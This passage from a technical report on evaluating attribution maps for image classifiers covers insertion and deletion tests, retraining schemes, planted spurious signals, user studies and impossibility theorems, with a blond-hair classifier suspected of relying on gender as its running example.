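With *r*_*i* = 0, the output falls by *w*_*i* *x*_*i*. The noise adds ½ on average, so *r*_*i* = *x*_*i* + ½ and the output falls by −½*w*_*i*. This depends only on the weight, as Picard and colleagues say, but the minus sign means that deletion should begin with the *lowest* weights. They seem to have missed the sign in their proof, and the plain gradient's usual order, highest first, would be the worst. Their general point still holds, because the best order changes with the filling.

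The formula is also the IG score of this model for the baseline *r*. IG therefore has an advantage whenever the tester fills the gaps with the map's baseline, which agrees with what Sturmfels and colleagues observed for blur. Suppose a beard pixel has brightness 0.1 and weight 4, and a blond hair pixel has brightness 0.8 and weight 2. With black as the filling, they contribute 0.4 and 1.6, so both support "blond" and the hair counts four times as much. With medium grey (0.5) and the same model and photograph, they contribute −1.6 and 0.6, so the beard is now strong evidence against "blond".

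### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Insertion and deletion also respond differently to the shape of a map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced an attribution method based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. The method hides random patches of a photograph and scores each patch by how strongly the classifier's output depends on whether that patch is visible. For a ResNet50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the HSIC maps had the best deletion score, 0.105 against 0.114 for RISE, but RISE had the higher insertion score, 0.554 against 0.481.

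Novello and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two measures work. Deletion starts from a recognisable photograph, so a map does well if it pinpoints a few regions whose removal ruins the prediction. Insertion starts from almost nothing, so a map does better if it spreads its scores more widely and adds useful secondary evidence early. This would favour HSIC's sharp maps in deletion and RISE's more diffuse maps in insertion.

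Suppose the network calls a picture of 100 patches blond only if it sees both a patch of hair and the outline of the head. A sharp map ranks the hair first and the outline last. Deleting the first patch destroys the prediction, so the deletion score is near 0, which is almost perfect. Insertion restores the prediction only with the last patch, so the insertion score is also near 0, which is poor. A broader map that ranks the two patches 10th and 20th gets a worse deletion score, about 0.10, but a far better insertion score, about 0.80.

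Hair colour is probably closer to the opposite case, because many patches of hair show the same colour and any one of them may be enough. The classifier would then recognise the colour early during insertion, and would keep recognising it during deletion until nearly all the hair was gone. A mediocre deletion score for a hair-colour classifier therefore does not necessarily mean that the map is bad.

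The ImageNet results of Novello and colleagues only weakly support the natural guess that IG's scattered, pixel-sized scores do best on deletion and worst on insertion. Among 12 methods and variants tested on four networks, IG ranked 8th, 5th, 1st and 4th on deletion, and 8th, 8th, 7th and 9th on insertion. It tended to do better on deletion, but it came first there only once and never came last on insertion. It would be useful to know how IG maps behave on faces.

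Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report both scores for CelebA faces in *Less is More*, using one photograph each of 2,000 people. Their ResNet-101 identifies the person, not the hair colour. They did not test IG on these faces, so their results neither confirm nor refute the guess. The table gives the results for the existing methods. Kernel SHAP estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions.

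| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.570 | 0.144 |
| HSIC | 0.569 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.525 | 0.148 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.525 | 0.141 |
| Plain gradient | 0.463 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.372 | 0.287 |

HSIC again has the best deletion score, and it now trails on insertion by only a thousandth. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth maps and comes last on both measures, so spreading out the attribution scores does not help a map that highlights the wrong places. Map shape can decide which of two good maps scores higher, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking.

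Chen and colleagues also improved all of these scores without changing the network. They used an existing map to divide each photograph into small groups of patches, then searched for a better order by adding, at each step, the group that most increased a combined objective. Part of that objective was how closely the network's internal representation of the visible part matched that of the whole photograph. For Grad-CAM, insertion rose from 0.372 to 0.493 and deletion fell from 0.287 to 0.155. For HSIC, insertion rose only from 0.569 to 0.575.

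These gains show that the insertion score partly measures how hard someone has searched for a good order. Optimizing for the score can produce orders that change the prediction as much as possible but no longer describe how the model works, according to 2024 work by Wang and Wang cited in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026). Fixed-order insertion with two regions has only two possible orders, so there is little room for such a search.

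The search can still help explain mistakes. Chen and colleagues took 400 misclassified photographs of birds and looked for the parts that most raised the probability of the correct species. The highest probability reached as parts were added averaged 0.45 with their search and 0.25 with the HSIC order. In one example, they identified a dark background as the cause of the error. For a blond man classified as "not blond", a tester could run the same search and check whether it adds the face last. The peak of the curve is more informative here than the area under it, although the picture at the peak may again be unlike any photograph.

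*Less is More* (2025), the method's successor, drops the original's assumption that each added part contributes less as more of the picture becomes visible. Some parts matter only in combination, and others lower the output. The effect of inserting the face can therefore depend on whether the hair is already there, which is another reason to test both insertion orders.

### A few meaningless pixels can be enough

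Even a correct, high insertion score may rest on pixels that mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident. Their procedure repeatedly finds the pixel whose loss lowers the class's probability least and replaces it with an average colour. They call the pixels that last longest a *sufficient input subset* if the network still gives the class a probability above a chosen threshold.

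The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for a network to assign a class a probability of 99%. One network, a ResNet18, classified pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% on full pictures. Four people who tried to classify such pictures were right 19.2% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The network's accuracy dropped to the same 10% when the pixels were chosen at random.

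For ImageNet, the researchers used a faster version of the procedure that follows the network's gradients. An Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels to reach a probability of 90%, and these pixels were often near the edge of the picture. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table.

An insertion order that began with such pixels would score very well. If the probability reached 0.99 after 5% of the pixels and stayed there, the score would be about 0.94, yet the tester would have learned little about which property of the picture the network uses. Carter and colleagues did not study CelebA, but choosing between two answers probably requires no more evidence than choosing among ten, so a few scattered pixels could plausibly be enough for the network to answer "blond".

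The sufficient pixels also differ between networks. Carter and colleagues used one ResNet18 to reduce images to 5% of their pixels, then gave these images to another ResNet18 that differed only in its random initialization. Accuracy fell to 25.8%. But new networks trained only on such reduced images reached 95.0% accuracy on reduced test images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real patterns in the dataset, not just quirks of one network.

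That conclusion may be too strong, because the original network's answer determines which pixels stay, and their arrangement could itself reveal the class. A new network could learn to recognise the arrangement without using much of what the pixels show. Carter and colleagues reduced this risk by using the predicted class instead of the true label, but the two agree about 95% of the time.

Inserting whole regions makes meaningless subsets less of a problem, since a person can interpret a full head of hair. But sufficiency is still different from reliance. For example, either feature alone is sufficient in a model with *z* = −3 + 6*h* + 6*f*. On the blond woman's photograph, this model's hair-first score is 0.74, higher than model A's 0.69, yet it also calls a dark-haired woman blond with a probability of 0.95. This shows up in the face-first run, which also scores 0.74.

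Carter and colleagues found that averaging several networks, or randomly hiding pixels during training and testing, made the sufficient subsets larger. Both measures change the classifier, so they don't help much in testing an existing one.

### Remedies and their costs

The best-known way to deal with out-of-distribution images is *ROAR* (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test photograph, then trains a new network on the altered training set. Images with gaps are no longer out of distribution for this network, and removing the pixels that a good map scores highest should still greatly reduce accuracy. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

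The retraining test takes a lot of computation because every training photograph needs its own map. For the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA, IG with 50 steps takes more than eight million gradient calculations. The tester then has to train a new network for each fraction of removed pixels.

Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR's poor results for well-founded methods are partly an artefact of what they call the *sign issue*. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores and leaves those with negative scores, which may contain a lot of information about the label. In a picture of a kite, for example, parts of the kite had negative IG scores and stayed visible, so the retrained network could still recognise it. When the researchers removed pixels by absolute score instead, accuracy fell 6% below the result for random removal, as expected from a good map.

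For a blond man, ROAR would remove the hair and leave a beard with a negative score. The retrained network could then learn to use the beard, even if the original had barely used it. This is the most serious objection here, because retraining replaces the classifier being tested. Average accuracy is also too coarse a measure. A network that called nobody blond would still do well on it, so the tester should report worst-group accuracy.

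Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain, which they call KEAR (keep and retrain). To save time, they also adjust the existing network instead of training a new one. In the fastest version, they change only the last layer and use 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, making it about 100 times faster than KEAR. This keeps most of the original classifier intact, but the unchanged layers still process pictures with pixels removed, which they were not trained on.

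Carter and colleagues in effect ran a keep-and-retrain test when they trained new networks on 5% of the pixels. The networks did very well, although people could not recognise the pictures. High accuracy after keeping a map's top pixels therefore shows that those pixels contain enough information to predict the label, possibly through their arrangement, but not that they depict hair colour.

*ROAD* (remove and debias), by Rong and colleagues (2022), avoids retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the gap harder to detect. This *noisy imputation* only requires solving a set of linear equations for each picture. Cai and colleagues object that the filling may not match the attribution method's baseline, in which case the map describes the effect of a different change from the one the test makes.

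If the tester removes only part of the blond hair, ROAD fills the gap with an average of neighbouring pixels that is still blond, which restores much of the evidence the tester meant to remove. Like a blurred start, this makes hair look less important than it is. Removing all the hair at once reduces the problem, because the fill then comes mainly from skin and background.

Inpainting networks, which fill in missing areas, are no safer. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester deletes the snow, an inpainting network paints new snow and so restores the evidence the classifier uses. Similarly, an inpainting network trained on celebrity photographs might have learned that men are rarely blond. It could then give a man dark hair where it would give a woman blond hair, which would add the correlation under investigation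 to the test.

A proposal that needs much less computation is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so that a map has to do well on both. The difference is called *DiffID* or *symmetric relevance gain*, and computing it takes about twice as many evaluations as insertion alone. It only partly reduces the effect of map shape, because insertion scores usually vary more than deletion scores. For the ResNet50 of Novello and colleagues, the difference is 0.44 for RISE and 0.38 for HSIC, so RISE still ranks higher, as it does on insertion alone.

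The paper that proposed symmetric relevance gain found that it made rankings more consistent across replacement schemes. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 schemes, and the ranking again depended on the scheme. They think the earlier study left out the schemes that remove the most information. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score also cannot separate models A and B, because each model scores 0.69 on insertion and 0.31 on deletion in its own order, a difference of 0.38.

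As a remedy, Picard and colleagues design the filling for the network under test. They argue that a grey patch that looks empty to a person may not be empty for a network. They therefore adjust an image until activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so the output comes almost entirely from constants in the last layer. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for real photographs and change only how the frequencies line up. In their tests, this filling removed more information than standard schemes and stayed closer to the training data.

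The method needs only modest computation, since one image serves for every photograph, but the optimisation may not find the best solution, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure of closeness also uses the network's internal representation, which the method adjusts, so the good result partly follows from the method's design. The tests used networks trained on ImageNet, and a portrait with a patch of this texture in place of the face could still be very unlike the images used to train a face classifier.

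When two classifiers are compared and each starts from an image filled in for it, a difference in their hair-first scores may also come from the images rather than from reliance on hair. The tester can run both classifiers from both images and accept the difference only if it has the same sign with each image.

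## How the maps do on models whose reliance is known

An insertion run scores a map by how the network responds to altered pictures, so the result depends partly on how the tester alters them. Researchers can also test maps on a network whose reliance they know because they caused it. They add an artificial spurious feature, or *signal*, to the training photographs, train a network on them and verify that the network uses the signal. Then they check whether the maps reveal the signal.

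### Planting a signal and verifying that the network uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test, with IG among the methods, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the pictures of one class only. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals and the blur as a non-visible one.

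To measure reliance directly, they defined a *spurious score*. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the signal's class *j*. Then they added the signal and counted how often the answer changed to *j*:

spurious score = P(answer with signal = *j* | answer without signal ≠ *j*)

They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the three signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

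The spurious score is close to this report's definition of reliance, but it counts only changes large enough to change the predicted class. If the signal is the face cues typical of women and the class is "blond", Model B, which relies mostly on the face, scores 1 because it classifies both the dark-haired and the blond man as "not blond" without the cues and "blond" with them. Model A, which relies mostly on hair, scores 0 because it still classifies the dark-haired man as "not blond" after the tester adds the cues. It would count as normal, although the face changes its logit by 1.

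On CelebA, the score would also depend heavily on the choice of photographs. Most men labelled "not blond" have clearly dark hair, and a different face is unlikely to make a network call them blond. The score over all of them could therefore be below 0.1 even for a network that misclassifies half the blond men. A tester should calculate it separately for men with blond hair.

### What integrated gradients revealed

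To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

- *Known signal:* the spurious network's map of a picture with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
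- *Unknown signal:* the spurious and the normal network's maps of a picture without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user with only such pictures would notice nothing unusual.
- *False alarm, between networks:* the two networks' maps of a picture with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks as though it used the signal.
- *False alarm, against the ideal map:* the normal network's map of a picture with the signal, against the map that marks only the signal. Again, a high value is bad.

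The table gives the averages for IG with a black baseline.

| Comparison | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | – | – | – |

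When the picture contains the tag, IG marks it fairly well for hands and dogs and less well for knees. It largely misses the blurred background. However, the appendix has a second set of tables, with measures that the paper does not define. These tables seem to repeat the first comparison for hands, and in them IG scores 0.62 for the tag, 0.59 for the stripes and 0.49 for the blur. IG again does worst on the blur, but the gap is much smaller.

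The false alarms are more worrying for a tester. For dogs, the map's similarity to the ideal map is 0.79 when the network relies on the tag and 0.77 when it ignores the tag. For knees, the values are 0.47 and 0.41. The map separates the networks clearly only for hands, where the values are 0.67 and 0.46. The black baseline cannot be the main reason, because the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, has similar false-alarm values of 0.56, 0.42 and 0.76. The structural similarity measure may be partly responsible. An ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any mostly dark map will resemble it somewhat.

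Guided backpropagation had the highest values for a known tag, up to 0.88, but also the highest false-alarm values. Its maps hardly changed in the weight-randomisation check, so it seems to mark conspicuous details whether or not the network uses them.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second comparison that the methods do not alert a user to an unknown signal. The IG values support this less well than they imply. A similarity of 0.35 is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' maps of ordinary pictures did differ. But the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and the values mean little without that comparison. In practice, a user also has only one network, and a slightly unusual map of an untagged hand does not suggest that the network relies on hospital tags.

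### Two hundred people judge a network

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups which spurious signals might be present. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

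The study's only attribution maps were SmoothGrad maps, so it did not cover IG. It also included concept scores (TCAV), which measure how much a user-chosen property affects the output, and influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
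|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and had concept scores gave the spurious network a median rating that amounted to a rejection. Participants who had not heard about the signals gave it a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, while they gave the normal network a 4 in both cases. The maps apparently raised some doubt about the spurious network, but not enough for people to reject it.

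### Gender lies between the tag and the blur

Testing whether a hair-colour classifier uses gender is the more favourable case, because the tester already suspects a signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise such testers to choose pictures that contain the suspected signal and to explain the output associated with it. For hair colour, that means making maps for the "blond" output on pictures of women and for the "not blond" output on pictures of men.

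Gender cues differ in how visible they are. Lipstick and a full beard, much like the tag, have clear outlines and a predictable place in the picture. Skin smoothness and jaw shape are more like the blur, faint and spread over a large area. A map might mark the lipstick correctly but miss most of the fainter cues, and so understate how much the network relies on gender.

Maps can also raise false alarms, because every portrait contains a face that a map can mark even when the classifier makes little use of gender. A tester therefore needs a comparison network known to make little use of gender, perhaps one trained on equal numbers from all four groups and checked with the spurious score. If the face's share of the attribution is about as large in that network's maps, a bright face is little evidence that the classifier under test relies on gender.

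A clean map is no guarantee either, because people can alter a network so that its maps look harmless while its reliance remains.

### Networks that cannot do without the planted feature

In an earlier study, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues built the reliance into the data more strictly. They object that a network trained on pictures with a planted signal can often classify them without using it. They checked an older dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. A network could reach high accuracy using the background alone, the animals alone, or both, so nobody could say in advance what a correct map should mark.

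Their remedy is *label reassignment*. For a task with two classes, they keep each picture's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content of the pictures can then be right on at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*) of them on average. With *r* = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the label. They then alter the pictures in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark, so any network that is right much more than half the time must be using the alteration. On a test set of 200 pictures, the chance of getting 95% right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

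They applied this to photographs of similar bird species and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on photographs altered with a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the map's absolute attribution should fall within the altered region. None of the five methods tested achieved this consistently, and IG was not among them. SHAP, of which Kernel SHAP is one version, did best. On average it placed 69% of the attribution in the altered region, but that region covered 40% of the picture, so a uniform map would have placed 40% there.

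Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alteration was and tracked the maps during training, as the networks came to depend on the alteration. Only SHAP with watermarks consistently behaved as expected. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised *r* so that the birds became useful again. The theory behind SHAP implies that, for a perfect network, the altered region should receive a share of at least 1.5 − *r*, or 70% when *r* is 0.8. Many maps fell outside that range.

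In one of their results, the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can use either. The absence of a beard is likewise evidence for "woman", and so for "blond" in a classifier that relies on gender. A map may clearly mark a man's beard but not a woman's bare chin, even though the network uses the same cue for both.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a *dry run* before using a method on the real network. Developers train networks that are guaranteed to use a certain feature and check that the method finds it. A tester could do this on CelebA by reassigning the hair labels at random and adding lipstick to every picture in one class. This would test whether IG can find lipstick in a portrait, but not whether it can find a jawline.

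### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The experiments with planted signals described so far date from 2021 and 2022. No one seems to have repeated all four comparisons on newer networks, but several later studies test parts of the result.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on pictures with a marker in a 5 by 5 pixel corner and records how often the brightest point of a map falls in that corner. On pictures with the marker, this happened in 96% of plain gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps, which agrees with the finding that maps can confirm a visible signal. On pictures without the marker, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

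*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a planted red patch. When the network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, the Grad-CAM map mostly highlighted the sheep. The patch showed up only with a method that traces a prediction back to the training pictures and marks the pixels in them that influenced it.

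This result comes from one example and the other from a whole test set, so it is weaker evidence. A missing signal may also be easier to locate when its position is fixed, because an empty corner is then informative. CelebA faces sit in roughly the same position, so a missing beard could in principle show up on the chin, as the missing marker did in the corner. But Grad-CAM can highlight corners for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that on CelebA, maps of a network's default answer often do this. Anyone repeating the textbook's experiment should therefore check how often an ordinary network's maps peak in the same corner.

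*H-Sets* (2026) reports another success with a visible signal, again a compact patch present in the image. Its method scores groups of pixels that jointly affect the output, and it located a decoy patch beside handwritten digits even though the digits were much more conspicuous. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

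Two papers from 2025 suggest better designs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution across a whole collection, and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings from three networks. This gives the tester reference networks for comparison, which a single map does not provide. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* provides 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, and the tester can set the strength of each. These include demographic cues, as in a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. The paper uses the models to evaluate an automated investigator, but they would also suit tests of attribution maps well, because they cover the intermediate degrees of reliance that the thresholds of 0.85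 and 0.1 leave out. A hair-colour classifier may well fall in that range.

### Do maps help people predict a network?

An accurate map may still be of little use to its reader. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by asking people to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. The *utility* of a method is the accuracy of people who studied its maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied no maps, combined over the three rounds.

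In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people cannot easily tell apart. The third used a network's confusions between two fox species from ImageNet. A control group received maps that marked eye-catching areas and did not depend on the network.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
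|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky task is the closest to the question about gender, because the network relied on a spurious feature. After the third round, people who had studied IG maps predicted 73.2% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people without maps and 84.1% for people with Grad-CAM maps. IG's overall advantage was statistically significant in the leaves task but not in the husky task, and no method helped in the fox task.

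Colin and colleagues also checked whether faithfulness, measured by the deletion score, predicted how useful each method was to people. They found no clear relationship. If anything, the more faithful methods helped people slightly less, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six methods and three tasks, and no method helped on one of the tasks. The safer conclusion is that a good deletion score does not guarantee a useful map. The study did not test the insertion score.

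They attribute the failure on foxes to maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. If a network distinguishes two foxes by the shape of the ear, highlighting the ear in both maps does not help a viewer who cannot tell which shape the network associates with which fox. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. Hair poses the same problem, since a map that highlights it does not show whether the network is using its colour or its length.

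The methods in that study differed in sharpness and general appearance as well as faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this confound by simulating both the data and the classifier. It used curves over time instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about the subject. Each of 200 people saw highlighted regions that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials, they predicted the simulated classifier's answer in 20 more.

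People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. But they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The accuracy of an explanation therefore affects how well people predict, though apparently not in proportion, and a small gain on a faithfulness score may make no practical difference. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Baer and colleagues also found that some people predicted the answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Someone could learn to predict a hair-colour classifier's errors without realising that they depend on gender.

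### A theorem about complete methods

The experiments don't show whether a better method could fix these failures. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for a class of methods that includes IG and SHAP. The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

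The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its value in the photograph, and the baseline value lies outside the range of changes that the tester asks about.
2. The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does near the photograph, the class must also contain models that do the same there and follow other straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

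Suppose a tester looks only at the scores and decides whether the output depends on a feature near the photograph. The *sensitivity* of the decision rule is its lowest probability of detecting such a dependence in any model that has it. Its *specificity* is its lowest probability of clearing a model that does not. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and a rule that always reports a dependence has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to do better than such guessing, because for any score and any behaviour near the photograph, some model in the class has that score and that behaviour.

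Suppose a face cue is the only feature, with strength 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Completeness then fixes its score as the output at strength 1 minus the output at strength 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of slightly more of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Early rise, then flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
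| Rise, then fall | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Always flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The first three models have the same score but behave differently near the photograph. The second and fourth have different scores, although they behave the same near it.

The theorem may seem to miss the question about gender, which concerns a large change and not a slight one. If the baseline is the face the tester wants to compare with, the scores in the table state the effect of that change exactly, and the first assumption fails. But this exactness is lost as soon as hair and face interact. Take three invented models with both features at 0 in the baseline and at 1 in the photograph:

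| Model | Output | IG: hair and face | Output with hair only | Fall when the face alone returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | *hf* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | (*h* + *f*)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | *h* + *f* − *hf* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients (IG) gives all three models the same scores, although changing only the face removes the first model's entire output but does not affect the last model's. Fixed-order insertion distinguishes the models because it measures their output with the hair present and the face missing.

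Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since training might favour well-behaved models. They used five tabular datasets and three datasets of small pictures, with ten networks for each. They varied sampled pixels one at a time, by up to 10% of the pixel's range, and checked whether the scores predicted how much the output would change. On pictures, IG, SHAP and even the plain gradient did about as well as guessing. On some of the tables, the simpler methods did clearly better. The result for pictures counts less against region sums than it may seem to, because a single pixel has hardly any effect in most networks. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

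The strongest reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst model in a rich class, and a tester may know more about the network at hand. If the output is a sum of separate contributions, as the logits of models A and B are, IG recovers them exactly. But scores can mislead even on simple models. For the curves *ax*ⁿ − *x* with a random *a*, Bilodeau and colleagues state that the sign of a complete method's score at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. This holds for baselines that average zero, a condition their proposition omits. With *n* = 2 and a single baseline at 0.775, the disagreement falls to about 2%, so a baseline close to the photograph helps a good deal.

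The other way out is to query the network directly: change the feature and record the output. For one feature, *n* random changes detect a dependence with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change tried, ε the smallest effect that counts, and *L* a limit on how steeply the output can change. If the tester wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05 and *L* is 1, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for ten features, so trying combinations of thousands of face pixels is hopeless. A tester who can treat the whole face as one feature needs far fewer.

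Later theoretical work supports this caution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every such method depends on assumptions, for instance about the baseline, and that a tester should report them with the map. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features go together in the data, as hair colour and gender do, no ranking of them can be faithful, put every pair in order, and stay the same for equally good models. Models A and B show the conflict, because a ranking shared by both must be wrong for one. The proof rules out a general answer for every network trained on the same photographs, but it does not prevent a tester from finding the answer for one particular network.

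### Casper's case against the field

Stephen Casper, who studies interpretability from an engineer's point of view, argues more broadly that researchers too often declare a new attribution method successful after looking at a few maps, or evaluate it with a measure that no engineer needs. In 2023 he and his colleagues tested 16 methods on networks with a planted *trojan*, a small pattern that makes the network give a chosen answer. They measured the average difference between each map and an ideal map of the pattern.

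Most of the methods usually beat a simple edge detector. But all except occlusion, a sliding-window method from 2013, did worse than a blank map almost every time.

The blank map wins partly because of how error is measured. If the pattern covers 1% of the pixels, a blank map has an average error of 0.01. A map that marks the pattern perfectly but has faint noise of 0.02 everywhere else has an error of about 0.02, so it scores worse even though anyone could see the pattern in it. Casper acknowledges that a map can lose to the blank one and still be informative. He adds that the blank map is still easy to beat, since a map that marked a single pixel of the pattern and nothing else would have a lower error.

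His more basic objection is that a map describes the network's response to one input, so it offers little help in predicting how the network will respond to very different inputs. He argues that an engineer could learn as much by looking at how the network handles examples from a test set. When he wrote, he knew of no study that compared the two approaches. A 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues made a related comparison and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found attribution maps no more helpful to people than similar pictures from the training set.

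Much of this objection is right for hair colour, since a table of accuracies for the four groups reveals the problem with blond men faster than any collection of maps. But the objection depends on the test set containing examples that reveal the problem. Without them, a tester could still tell models A and B apart by their IG maps.

Casper concedes that some methods occasionally help people predict a network's behaviour, and he names one case in which they led to something new. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues used word attributions to find texts that a language classifier would get wrong. People used the scores to guess which words to change, then tested the changes on the classifier. This took a great deal of human work and searched only near existing examples.

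## Confirming the finding by other tests

A tester can use a map of a face to get ideas for what to test next, as word scores were used in Ziegler's project. If the network calls a blond man "not blond" and the map gives negative scores to his chin, the tester can hypothesize that signs of gender on the chin lowered the output, but then has to confirm this with other tests.

### Accuracy by group

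A test of accuracy by group needs correct hair labels as well as enough labelled photographs of blond men. Suppose that annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of the non-blond people in CelebA's test set as blond. About 38 of the 180 men labelled blond would then not be blond, and neither would about 49 of the 2,480 women labelled blond. A classifier that judged hair colour perfectly would score 79% on the men labelled blond and 98% on the women, a gap of 19 points, without relying on gender.

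Label errors cannot explain the whole gap that Sagawa and colleagues measured, because regularised Group DRO did far better on the worst group with the same labels. But label errors could account for much of a ten-point gap.

Even with perfect labels, a gap between men and women does not show which property causes it. The table gives the outputs of the three invented models for four blond people. Models A and B rely mainly on hair colour and the face, and model C relies mainly on hair length.

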